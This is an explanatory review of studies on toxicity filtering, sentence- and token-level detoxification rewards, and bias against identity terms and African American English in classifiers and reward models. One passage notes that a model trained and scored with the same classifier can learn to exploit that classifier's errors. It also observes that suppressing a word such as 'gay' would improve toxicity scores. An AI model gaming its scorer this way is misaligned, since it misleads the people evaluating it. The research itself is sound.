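None of these audits involved training a language model on the filtered text, so they can't show how much a model loses. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, the DeepMind study, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on all of C4 and three more from scratch on only the pages that scored below 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. C4 had already been through the blocklist, so the training text for these three had passed two filters.

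The thresholds are far stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that the DeepMind researchers consider sensible for moderating comments. Only 0.6 percent of C4's pages have a Perspective score of 0.5 or more, which marks them as more likely toxic than not. The strictest filter deleted 78 percent of the corpus, or about 130 pages for each page in that group.

| Training pages | Share of C4 kept | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Loss on pages scoring below 0.1 | Loss on pages scoring 0.5 or more |
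|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Below 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Below 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Below 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter achieved most of the reduction in toxicity and barely worsened the model's predictions on clean pages. Tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the last step, lowered the probability of toxicity by only 0.03 and raised the loss on clean pages by 0.15. It also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can follow a long passage, from 43.9 percent to 34.9 percent. The model scored 50.1 percent without filtering, and an unfiltered model less than a third of the size scored 41.9 percent.

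A shortage of data is probably not the reason. Each model trained on about 77 million sequences (300,000 steps of 256 each), and even the smallest corpus had 78 million pages, so training would not have repeated pages many times. The researchers also saw no sign of overfitting. The remaining pages were probably less varied, but training a model on a random 22 percent of C4 would have tested this better.

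### Loss gaps by gender, ethnicity and dialect

The DeepMind researchers next compared each filtered model's loss with the unfiltered model's on text about different groups. For gender, they used 3,204 Wikipedia sentences about actors, and for ethnicity, they used 7,657 about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds.

Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but the loss for women rose more. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model did best on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), but filtering raised the loss most for this group. The loss also rose more for African Americans and Asian Americans than for European Americans.

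These effects of the toxicity filter are probably unintended, since encyclopedia sentences about actors are seldom abusive. The low thresholds are a likely explanation. If an identity term raises a harmless page's score from 0.03 to 0.06, the change makes no difference to a moderator who removes comments above 0.8, but a filter set at 0.05 deletes the page. Jigsaw's work on reducing bias in Perspective concentrated on the higher scores that moderators use, so small errors near zero may have received little attention.

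The study tested dialect on tweets that a statistical model had classified as AAE or mainstream English with a probability above 0.8. The model trained on unfiltered data already had a higher loss on AAE tweets (5.53, a perplexity of about 252) than on mainstream tweets (4.77, a perplexity of about 118). Filtering widened this difference, consistent with Xu and colleagues' findings for GPT-2.

The dialect result is weaker evidence than the results for gender and ethnicity because the tweets were not paired texts and nobody had removed the toxic ones. Perspective scored 27.9 percent of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of the mainstream ones. A model trained without toxic pages should get worse at predicting toxic tweets, so its loss would rise more on the AAE tweets if they really contained more abuse. The same would happen if Perspective overestimated the toxicity of harmless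 AAE. Measuring loss on tweets that AAE speakers had judged harmless would have distinguished the two explanations.

### False alarms after detoxification

The filtered models still wrote some text that Perspective scored as toxic. People judged far fewer of the high-scoring outputs toxic than the scores implied, and this disagreement grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest interventions, people judged most of the outputs scoring above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

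Some of Perspective's mistakes were probably caused by part of a word. It gave 0.90 to a description of a pale ale with "a hint of spiciness" and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass lessons that mentioned "spiccato", a bowing technique. Five of seven examples in one list contain a word beginning with the same four letters, which are also a slur for Hispanic people.

Identity terms were more common in the high-scoring outputs of the model trained on filtered pages. Among outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of those from the unfiltered model and 30.2 percent of those from the model trained on pages scoring below 0.05. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

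The jump could have happened even if the filtered model wrote about gay people no more often than before. If filtering had removed 90 percent of the other flagged outputs and left those with "gay" alone, the share with "gay" would have risen from 4.1 to 30 percent. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged outputs with "gay" and judged 34 percent toxic, 32 percent false alarms and 34 percent unclear.

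Nearly a third of the remaining "toxicity" involves one identity term, so the easiest way for a developer to improve the score further would be to stop the model from writing that word.

### Human ratings of output in two dialects

The DeepMind researchers also used the tweets as prompts, and compared Perspective's view of the continuations with the view of human raters.

| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | Mainstream prompts |
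|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Probability of toxicity (Perspective) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Unfiltered | Average human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | Probability of toxicity (Perspective) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | Average human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective detected more toxicity in both models' output after AAE prompts, whereas people found about the same amount for each dialect. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* cites this difference as a reason not to rely on automatic scores alone.

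That warning is sensible, but the comparison doesn't prove that Perspective was wrong about the dialects. The two measures are on different scales: the probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, while the human rating is an average over single continuations. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to 5.0 and 3.5 percent per continuation. The raters saw 100 samples for each model and dialect, with standard errors of two to four percentage points, so they could easily have missed a difference of 1.5 points. Their instructions also didn't mention dialect or race, and Sap and colleagues had shown that mentioning them affects such judgements.

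### Why a small loss gap can hide suppression

Although the loss gaps above are evidence of harm, an auditor can't treat a small gap as evidence of safety. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* proves this for output filtering, where a model generates texts until a classifier accepts one. The filter doesn't change the model's own probabilities, but one can still calculate how likely the model and filter together are to produce a given text.

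Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes a text x of n tokens. Suppose that the filter accepts every text it considers harmless, and accepts a flagged text with a small probability e. The combined system then produces x with probability

p_filtered(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

Here c(x) is the chance of acceptance, either 1 or e, and Z is the average chance of acceptance over everything the model might write. Since Z is an average of probabilities, it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. Since c(x) is never less than e,

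p_filtered(x) ≥ e × p(x)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and dividing by n gives the loss per token:

filtered loss ≤ original loss − ln(e)/n

The filter can therefore raise the loss by at most −ln(e)/n per token, however biased the classifier is. If the filter accepts 1 in 100 flagged texts, the limit for a 50-token text is 4.61/50, or 0.092 nats per token (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If the classifier flagged every sentence about Muslims, the system would reject 99 of every 100 such texts, but the loss on them would rise by less than 0.1 nats per token. For a 500-token page, the limit would be 0.009 nats per token.

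This happens because the filter rejects a text only once, while the loss averages that penalty over all its tokens. An auditor can undo the averaging by multiplying the loss gap by the number of tokens in the text. In the example, 0.092 × 50 is 4.6, and the exponential of 4.6 is about 100, so a flagged text became about 100 times less likely.

In the DeepMind study, a filter that flagged texts scoring above 0.05 and accepted only one flagged text in 100 million raised the loss by at most 0.05 on sentences about African Americans and 0.03 on those about European Americans. If the sentences were about 25 tokens long, flagging a sentence would add 18.4/25, or 0.74, to its loss per token, so these small average increases would correspond to roughly 7 percent and 4 percent of the sentences being almost impossible for the system to produce.

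The proof covers only output filtering, but the same concern applies to filtered training data. If a model learned the distribution of its training corpus perfectly, filtering the corpus before training would have the same effect as filtering the model's output. Real models learn imperfectly, so the limit is not exact for them.

Methods that act on every token have no such limit. GeDi applies its penalty at each step, and at a high setting it widened the gap between dialects by 4.8 nats per token. Comparing loss per token will therefore make a document filter look milder than a token-level method, even when both suppress the same texts almost completely.

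### Filtering and stereotypes

The strongest case for filtering comes from a controlled experiment on small models. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained models similar in design to Google's BERT on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, conversation and encyclopedia text. Classifiers marked 3.39 percent of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' stereotype bias and slightly lowered their scores on tests of grammar and general knowledge.

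To check that the toxic content was responsible, the researchers removed the same number of non-toxic sentences in a separate run. Performance fell by about as much, but bias did not fall as much. This result supports the view that toxic sentences teach a model stereotypes. The DeepMind study had no such control. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a larger language model helped less, possibly because the rewritten sentences carried that model's own biases.

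The measure used shows a benefit, but it can't detect collateral suppression. It uses pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it, and counts how often the model rates the first as more likely. A score of 50 percent counts as unbiased. A model that has learned to treat a group fairly would score near 50, but so would a model that knows too little about the group to favor either sentence. The control run rules out a general loss of knowledge as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a loss confined to particular groups. One of the classifiers was Detoxify, which may be biased against minorities, so the deleted sentences may well have included harmless ones about them. Trhlik and colleagues did not test dialects, and they recommend confirming results from such small models on larger ones.

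Their filter removed sentences and kept the rest of each document. Filters can also remove single tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that token filtering removed medical knowledge with less damage to other abilities than document filtering did, but they did not study toxicity.

### Keeping toxic text in the corpus

Other researchers argue for leaving toxic text in the training data and dealing with the toxicity later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points.

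Training on more 4chan text made the models more toxic, but also better at recognising toxicity. The researchers then steered the models during generation by shifting their internal activations away from a direction associated with toxic text. Up to a point, models trained on more toxic text were less toxic after steering than those trained on none, and they kept more of their general ability.

The proposed explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for them overlap. In a toy model, Li and colleagues found that rare concepts overlapped most with others. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with those for unrelated concepts, and steering the model away from toxicity would suppress those concepts too. DeepMind's results offer some support. A toxicity classifier built on the internal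 representations of its most strictly filtered model was less accurate than one built on the unfiltered model, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.73 against 0.78.

If identity terms are among the concepts that overlap with toxicity, heavy filtering could make later detoxification more harmful to the groups those terms name. Li and colleagues did not test this. Adding 4chan posts is a risky remedy because 4chan users often mention minorities to insult them. This increases the share of identity terms that appear in abuse, the same imbalance that biased Jigsaw's early classifier. Adding harmless text by and about those groups would avoid that problem, but Li and colleagues did not test that either.

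## Toxicity rewards for each sentence in reinforcement learning

Developers who leave toxic text in the training data have to make the model less toxic afterwards, often with reinforcement learning. Usually a reward model gives each answer a single score, so one toxic sentence lowers the reward for every word in the answer. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested a toxicity reward after every sentence instead.

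### The reward formula

Reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. Wu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict from the text so far how much reward is still to come. PPO then compares these predictions with the actual rewards. If the reward after a token is higher than predicted, the token has a positive advantage and PPO makes it more likely in that context, while a lower reward than predicted makes it less likely.

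When each answer gets a single reward, the reward arrives at the last token, and the value model has to learn which earlier tokens led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and more frequent rewards make it easier.

A model trained only to please a scorer can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The reward formula therefore includes a charge for moving away from the original model:

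r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) × w_k × R_k(x, y, j) − β × log[ P(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t) ]

Here r_t is the reward for token a_t, and s_t is the text before it. The first part adds up rewards over error types k and segments j of the answer y to the prompt x. Reward model R_k rates each segment, w_k is its weight, and the indicator 1(t = T_jk) is 1 only at the segment's last token, so that token receives the whole reward for the segment. In the second part, P is the current model's probability for the token, P_init is the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the original model.

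The formula allows for several error types, but the detoxification experiment has only one, with Perspective as the reward model. The two versions of the reward are:

- One per answer: 1 − Perspective(whole answer)
- One per sentence: Perspective(sentences 1 to j−1) − Perspective(sentences 1 to j)

A sentence that raises the toxicity score of the text so far from 0.10 to 0.60 receives a reward of −0.50, and one that lowers the score receives a positive reward.

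### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and compared the two rewards with GeDi and DExperts, two methods that steer the model during generation. For each test prompt, they sampled four answers of up to 48 tokens. The toxicity column gives the expected maximum toxicity over these four answers. They measured the answers' perplexity with a larger model, GPT-2 XL.

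| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward per answer | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards cut toxicity by 58 percent, compared with 32 percent for a single reward per answer. They also reduced toxicity much faster during training and left fluency almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues suggest that a sentence reward is a stronger signal because it shows where the toxic content is. However, sentence rewards require more queries to Perspective for each answer.

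The size of the advantage is uncertain because the two runs also differed in β. The researchers searched the same range of settings for both rewards and chose ones that gave similar perplexity, which left β at 0.3 for whole answers and 0.1 for sentences. They report that a higher β raises toxicity and lowers perplexity. The weaker penalty on drift in the sentence run therefore probably explains some of its lower toxicity and faster learning. A lower β would have made the whole-answer model less toxic but also less fluent, and it was already the less fluent of the two, so the sentence reward still seems to give the better trade-off between toxicity and fluency.

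The experiment also tests granularity only on a small scale, since 48 tokens is just two or three ordinary sentences. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) provides some further support, as it found that intermediate rewards from a language model acting as a critic also made detoxification more sample-efficient.

Wu and colleagues did not measure dialect or identity coverage. They reported toxicity, perplexity and the variety of word sequences in the output, and a model that stopped writing "gay" could do well on all three. They also used Perspective both to train the models and to evaluate them, so a low toxicity score partly reflects how well a model has learned to get low scores from Perspective, including by exploiting its errors. They could easily have measured the loss on harmless AAE tweets or tweets with identity terms, as Xu and colleagues had done two years earlier.

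*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) still plots toxicity against perplexity for GPT-2 Large, included for comparison with earlier studies, and for three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Harm scores for each token

Developers have mostly tested newer token-level rewards on tasks such as mathematics and summarization. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to toxicity. Their method, *RED*, rewards each token with the change it makes to a reward model's score. RED needs no new reward model, because an existing one can score an unfinished answer after each token.

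The experiment used a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. Harmfulness is broader than toxicity and can include dangerous advice in polite language. A "cost model" trained on the harm judgements supplied the penalty and also rated the final answers.

| Model and training method | Safe answers, one reward per answer | Safe answers, token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, PPO, fixed weights | 50.3% | 54.9% |
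| LLaMA 7B, PPO, adjustable weights | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA 7B, RLOO, fixed weights | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, PPO, fixed weights | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, PPO, adjustable weights | 51.6% | 57.3% |

Token rewards clearly helped in three cases, made no difference in one and did harm in one. The harmful case used RLOO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and has no value model. Its helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27 as safety fell, so token rewards seem to have made the model better at pursuing helpfulness, the easier of two conflicting goals. These are overall rates, with no breakdown by dialect or social group.

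*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) estimates a token's contribution by masking one or two words at a time. Its tests include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "kill the program". These tests come closer to measuring the suppression of harmless language, but they concern refusals rather than dialect or identity terms.

### Why the sentence rewards add up to the whole-text score

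Finer rewards sound as if they would teach the model a different lesson, but rewards built from changes in score have the same total as a single reward. Write P₀ for Perspective's score before the answer starts and P₁, P₂ and P₃ for its scores after each of three sentences. The rewards add up to

(P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + (P₂ − P₃) = P₀ − P₃

The middle scores cancel in a telescoping sum. The single reward would be 1 − P₃. The two totals differ by 1 − P₀, which is the same for every answer and so does not affect which answers training favors. RED's token rewards cancel in the same way.

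This is a case of a general theorem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what one can add to a reward without changing which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best. They proved that it is safe to add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards, usually 1 in text generation. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, even a badly mistaken one. In tasks that end, it must be zero in the final state, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out.

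The theorem applies to toxicity if Φ is minus the Perspective score of the unfinished text, and zero once the answer is complete. Adding F to the single reward then gives each sentence its change in score, plus a constant 1 at the end. The sentence reward is therefore potential-based shaping of the whole-answer reward, and both have the same best policy. Without the zero at the end, a developer who added the change in score for every sentence, including the last, to the single reward would count the final toxicity score twice, which has the same effect as halving β.

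The best policy also has a simple form. If R(y) is the total reward for answer y before the charge for drifting, the best policy writes y with probability

p_best(y) = p_init(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every R(y) multiplies the top and Z by the same amount and changes nothing.

The formula gives a rough idea of how strongly a biased scorer could suppress a dialect. In 2019, Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06. With those scores and β = 0.3, the best policy would divide the odds of the AAE sentence, relative to its mainstream equivalent, by about 19. With β = 0.1, it would divide them by about 7,300. These are not estimates for any real model, because Wu and colleagues' models stopped well short of the best policy and Perspective has changed since 2019. But they show that splitting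 the reward into smaller units can't remove an error that is still in the final score, and that the choice of β can matter far more than the choice of unit.

### A harmless sentence, word by word

The theorem applies only to the result of perfect training. The path to that result does change, and real training stops before reaching it. Wu and colleagues, for instance, kept the version of each model with the lowest toxicity on validation prompts.

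In an invented example, a classifier overreacts to the word "gay" in the sentence "My aunt is gay and she bakes bread". The score rises from 0.05 before that word to 0.45 after it, then falls to 0.25 by the end because the harmless ending partly offsets the increase.

| Words | Score afterwards | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| My aunt is | 0.05 | 0 |
| gay | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| and she bakes bread | 0.25 | +0.20 |
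| Total | | −0.20 |

(The score before the first word is also 0.05.)

Suppose the trainer gives a single reward for the whole answer and subtracts the average reward, and the average answer has a toxicity score of 0.05. This answer is then 0.20 worse than average, so all eight words receive −0.20. "Bakes" and "bread" also appear in answers without "gay", where they receive about zero, so their average penalty shrinks over many examples, while "gay" is penalized nearly every time. The model does learn to avoid "gay", but it takes many answers to single it out.

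When each step has its own reward, "gay" immediately receives −0.40, twice the total penalty for the sentence. The later +0.20 offsets part of this, depending on a PPO setting, λ, which shrinks a reward by a factor of λ for every token that separates it from the action. At Wu and colleagues' value of 0.95, with a value model that predicts nothing yet, a reward four tokens later counts for 81 percent, so the net penalty on "gay" is −0.24. If the reassuring words were a separate sentence ending 20 tokens later, their reward would count for only 36 percent and the net penalty would be −0.33. As the value model learns that the score usually recovers after "gay", the penalty shrinks towards −0.20.

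Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why the difference is greatest early on. For several standard algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates of each state's value include the potential. Those algorithms are simpler than PPO, but the idea carries over. Rewarding changes in Perspective's score is much like starting training with value estimates based on Perspective's score for the text so far. This helps early training when the scores are accurate, but if Perspective wrongly scores "gay" as toxic, training starts with a bias against the word.

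Li and colleagues found that RED still beat a single reward after they added random noise to every token's reward and adjusted the last one to keep the total fixed. This suggests that RED tolerates random errors, which fall on different words each time and average out, but a classifier's bias against "gay" affects the same word every time. Keeping the total fixed also made the errors cancel within each sentence. If the score in the example had returned to 0.05 by the end, the step rewards would likewise have been −0.40 and +0.40, and with long enough training they would not have discouraged the model from producing the sentence.

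### Other ways of dividing the reward

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide the reward using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Instead of only going from left to right, they blank out parts of a text, put them back in different orders, and average how much each part changes the score. In the example, suppose the sentence with "gay" blanked out scores 0.05. Adding "gay" lowers the reward by 0.40 if it comes before the ending and by 0.20 if it comes after, so its share is −0.30, and the ending receives +0.10. The total is still −0.20, and Cao and colleagues prove that the best policy doesn't change. They tested the method on sentiment, summaries and following instructions, and models learned faster than with a single reward.

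Other schemes don't preserve the total. One scores each sentence on its own and adds up the penalties. "My aunt is gay. She bakes bread." might then get a penalty of 0.45 for the first sentence and 0.03 for the second, and the second sentence can't offset the first. If "My aunt is tall." gets 0.05, the total penalty is 0.40 higher for the text about the gay aunt than for the same text about a tall one. The difference would be 0.20 if the rewards followed the score of the whole text, with the text about the tall aunt ending at 0.05. At β = 0.1, the best policy would cut the relative odds of the text about the gay aunt to about 1/55 of their original value, instead of 1/7.

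*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that adding a reward not built from a potential can change the best policy, unless more is known about the task. Separate toxicity penalties for each sentence need not add up to a score for the whole text, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they preserve the best policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer episodes. By the same logic, a separate penalty for each sentence would favour shorter answers. Penalties in training outside reinforcement learning need not add up to a whole-text score either.

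A method can also penalize the wrong words. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan et al., 2026) estimates how much the score would change if each token were replaced by an empty one. Its method, P2T, ignores the direction of the change and gives the most influential tokens in a badly rated step the heaviest penalties. In the example, removing "gay" would lower the toxicity score by 0.20, and removing the ending would raise it by 0.20. If we treat the ending as a single token, P2T would penalize it as heavily as "gay", even though the ending lowered the toxicity score. A version that kept the direction did worse on the reasoning tasks P2T was designed for. P2T also keeps the original reward on every token as a baseline, because the token estimates can be noisy.

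Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that the noise is a reason to avoid dividing rewards too finely. People judge whole answers, and splitting those judgements among tokens can amplify uncertainty and spread the reward model's local quirks. Their method first divides the reward among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. With a sentence reward of −0.20, no word could receive a penalty larger than 0.20, so "gay" could not receive the −0.40 it gets in the step rewards. They designed the method to keep training stable, but it would also limit how much a biased scorer could penalise a single word.

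Human annotators seem to have a similar limit. In a separate experiment on answers to factual questions, Wu, Hu and colleagues asked pairs of workers to mark errors. The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92 percent of the time, and on whether a shorter segment contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text 83 percent of the time. Accurate labels for single words would probably be harder to collect.

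### Insults that appear near identity terms

Step rewards look much better than a single reward when the scorer is accurate. In "My boss is an idiot and my cousin is gay", again with invented scores, an accurate classifier's score rises from 0.05 to 0.75 at "idiot" and stays there. The step reward is −0.70 for "idiot" and zero for "gay". A single reward, compared with the same average as before, gives all ten words −0.70, including "gay".

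Word order matters because PPO also adjusts a token's probability based on the rewards that come after it. In "My cousin is gay and my boss is an idiot", the insult comes six words after "gay", so at λ = 0.95 about 74 percent of the penalty would initially count against "gay". Step rewards would help only once the value model had learned that "gay" doesn't make an insult more likely.

When rewards apply to whole texts, identity terms that often appear near insults accumulate penalties for those insults. Suppose that 58 percent of a model's answers containing "gay" were toxic, against 9.6 percent overall, as in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments. If every toxic answer received a penalty of 0.70, "gay" would receive an average penalty of 0.41 per answer and a typical word 0.07, even though the classifier made no mistakes. Perfect training would remove the problem, since the best policy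 treats two harmless texts with equal scores alike, whether or not they contain "gay". If training stops early, the model may well still avoid the word to some extent.

Localizing the penalty therefore helps when an identity term would otherwise be penalized for a nearby insult. It makes things worse when the scorer rates the term itself as toxic, because training then penalizes the word sooner and, at first, more heavily. The second case is probably common, because a classifier trained on labels for whole comments, like Jigsaw's early one, may have learned to rate identity terms as toxic from the insults they appeared with. A reward model that scores identity terms unevenly would pass on the same error. Dividing the score among sentences or tokens doesn't correct it.

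## Identity terms scored one at a time by reward models

Wu and colleagues took their toxicity rewards from Perspective, but chatbot developers more often use a reward model trained on people's preferences. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models each score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Homosexuals" was among the lowest-scored tokens in one model and "blacks" in another.

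### Training on preference pairs

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer is better. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Most are trained to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*:

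loss = −ln σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31.

This loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of −11 from one reward model can't be compared with −9 from another, but comparing ranks is safer.

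The loss can also lower a word's score when nobody objected to the word. A very simple reward model might add up one weight per word. Each training pair would then raise the weights of words that appear more often in the preferred answer and lower the weights of words that appear more often in the rejected one. If a worker asks for a joke about Jews and prefers a refusal to the joke, and only the joke contains "Jews", the weight of "Jews" falls along with the weights of the insulting words. Real reward models use context and can learn to distinguish the identity term from the insults, but they need enough harmless answers containing the term.

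### Scoring every token

Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Scoring every token as a complete answer takes one run of the model per token, which is feasible. Scoring every two-token answer would take about 16 billion runs, even with the smaller vocabulary.

Christian and colleagues picked nine models from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and added the best two-billion-parameter model. The clearest results on identity terms come from two small models by the same developer.

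The Llama-based reward model, which has three billion parameters, scored "freedom" highest. It gave "homosexuals" −11.31, the second-lowest score in the vocabulary, between a fragment of programming code and "jihadists". "Homosexual" was also among the ten lowest. The average score was −6.78 over the tokens that all ten models share.

The two-billion-parameter Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE". It gave "blacks" −9.25, against an average of −5.28, which put the word among the two dozen lowest-scoring tokens, along with "Hitler", "rapist" and "killers". "Pathologist" got the same score, so a very low score doesn't always reflect a social bias.

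The other eight models don't show the same pattern on this question. Their lowest-scoring tokens are mostly slurs, foreign words, fragments of code, and words about crime, sex, politics or war, and include hardly any ordinary names for minorities. So an auditor can't infer how one reward model scores "homosexuals" from how another does.

### Comparison with human rankings

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The data included about 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items by 12,515 users. The researchers had the models score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest "thing, person, or concept".

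| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

"Black people" fell from the top 3 percent to the bottom eighth. These figures are averages over all ten models, so the two small ones alone can't account for the drop.

Large disagreements were common, however. The average rank correlation between a model and the human ranking was 0.29 on Kendall's τ, so the two put a random pair of items in the same order only about 65 percent of the time. The website's users are volunteers and may not represent the public.

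A visitor who ranks "Black people" above "Electronics" is choosing between two things on a screen, while the reward model scores an answer that declares one racial group the greatest thing ever. A careful annotator might reject that answer for any race. Comparing the drop for "Black people" with the drop for "White people" would help separate a penalty for naming any race from one specific to naming Black people.

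### Longer answers and the word "Jews"

For answers of several tokens, Christian and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first developed to find text that makes chatbots break their rules. It starts from a filler string such as "x x" and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to find promising swaps. They ran it on the small Gemma-based model to search for the answers with the highest and lowest rewards.

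The lowest-scoring two-token answer found for the "greatest thing" prompt was "Jews" preceded by the name of a graphics package, which scored −11.16. For the "worst thing" prompt, it was "Jews" preceded by part of the name of a programming tool, which scored −11.92. The lowest-scoring three-token answer to the "worst thing" prompt contained "jewish" between bits of code.

The result depends on the question's exact wording and the answer's length. When the question asked for the "best thing" instead of the "greatest thing", the lowest-scoring two-token answer was a phrase about child rape. The lowest-scoring long answers were strings of code without identity terms. The search can also stop before it finds the lowest-scoring answer, so it shows that "Jews" can earn a very low reward in this model, but other words might score even lower.

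A low score for "Jews" as the worst thing ever is also desirable, since that answer is antisemitic, but the low score for "Jews" as the greatest thing is troubling.

### Rejected answers as the cause

Christian and colleagues suggest that identity terms appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected training answers, the same kind of imbalance that caused errors in Jigsaw's early classifier. They did not test this explanation on the training data, and they note that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a reward model's behaviour to its developers' specific choices.

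*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless preference dataset, offers partial support. For the "harmless" part of the dataset, workers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then compared its replies. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared in a larger share of prompts in this part than in the "helpful" part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part.

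But these counts cover prompts, which both answers in a pair share. In the simple model with one weight per word, a term that appears only in the prompt would cancel out. The explanation holds only if the term appears more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones.

Chehbouni and colleagues also labelled about 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmless part by hand. Only 12 percent were proper refusals or useful explanations. Another 44 percent were failures, such as nonsense or a request for more information, and the other 44 percent were harmful answers preferred because the alternative was worse. The failures fit the explanation, since a nonsensical answer will seldom name a group, but the harmful answers weaken it, because many of them may contain the same identity terms as the rejected ones. Counting the terms in preferred and rejected answers separately would be a much better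 test, and anyone could run it on a public dataset.

### Other explanations for the low scores

The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below nearly all other words. A plural noun for people is a poor answer to the question, but that alone can't explain the low score, because most words are poor answers too.

More plausibly, the reward models penalize one-word answers that name groups in general. Christian and colleagues added each token's scores for the "best thing" and the "worst thing" and listed the tokens with the lowest totals. The small Gemma-based model's list included "Jews", "Africans", "Asians", "Hispanics" and "gays", but also "Germans" and "whites". The small Llama-based model's list included "lesbians", "Muslims" and "Mexicans", but also "Republicans". Most of the groups on these lists are minorities, however. Each total also combines a low score for naming a group as the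 "worst thing", which is justified, with a low score for naming it as the "best thing", which may not be.

The choice of nouns explains some of the result, but not all of it. Many people find "blacks" and "homosexuals" dated or disparaging, and annotators may have been right to mark down answers containing them. The single-token method adds to this problem because it can test "blacks" but not the two-word phrase "Black people". However, "lesbians" and "Asians" are ordinary terms, and "Black people" did badly in the comparison with EloEverything.

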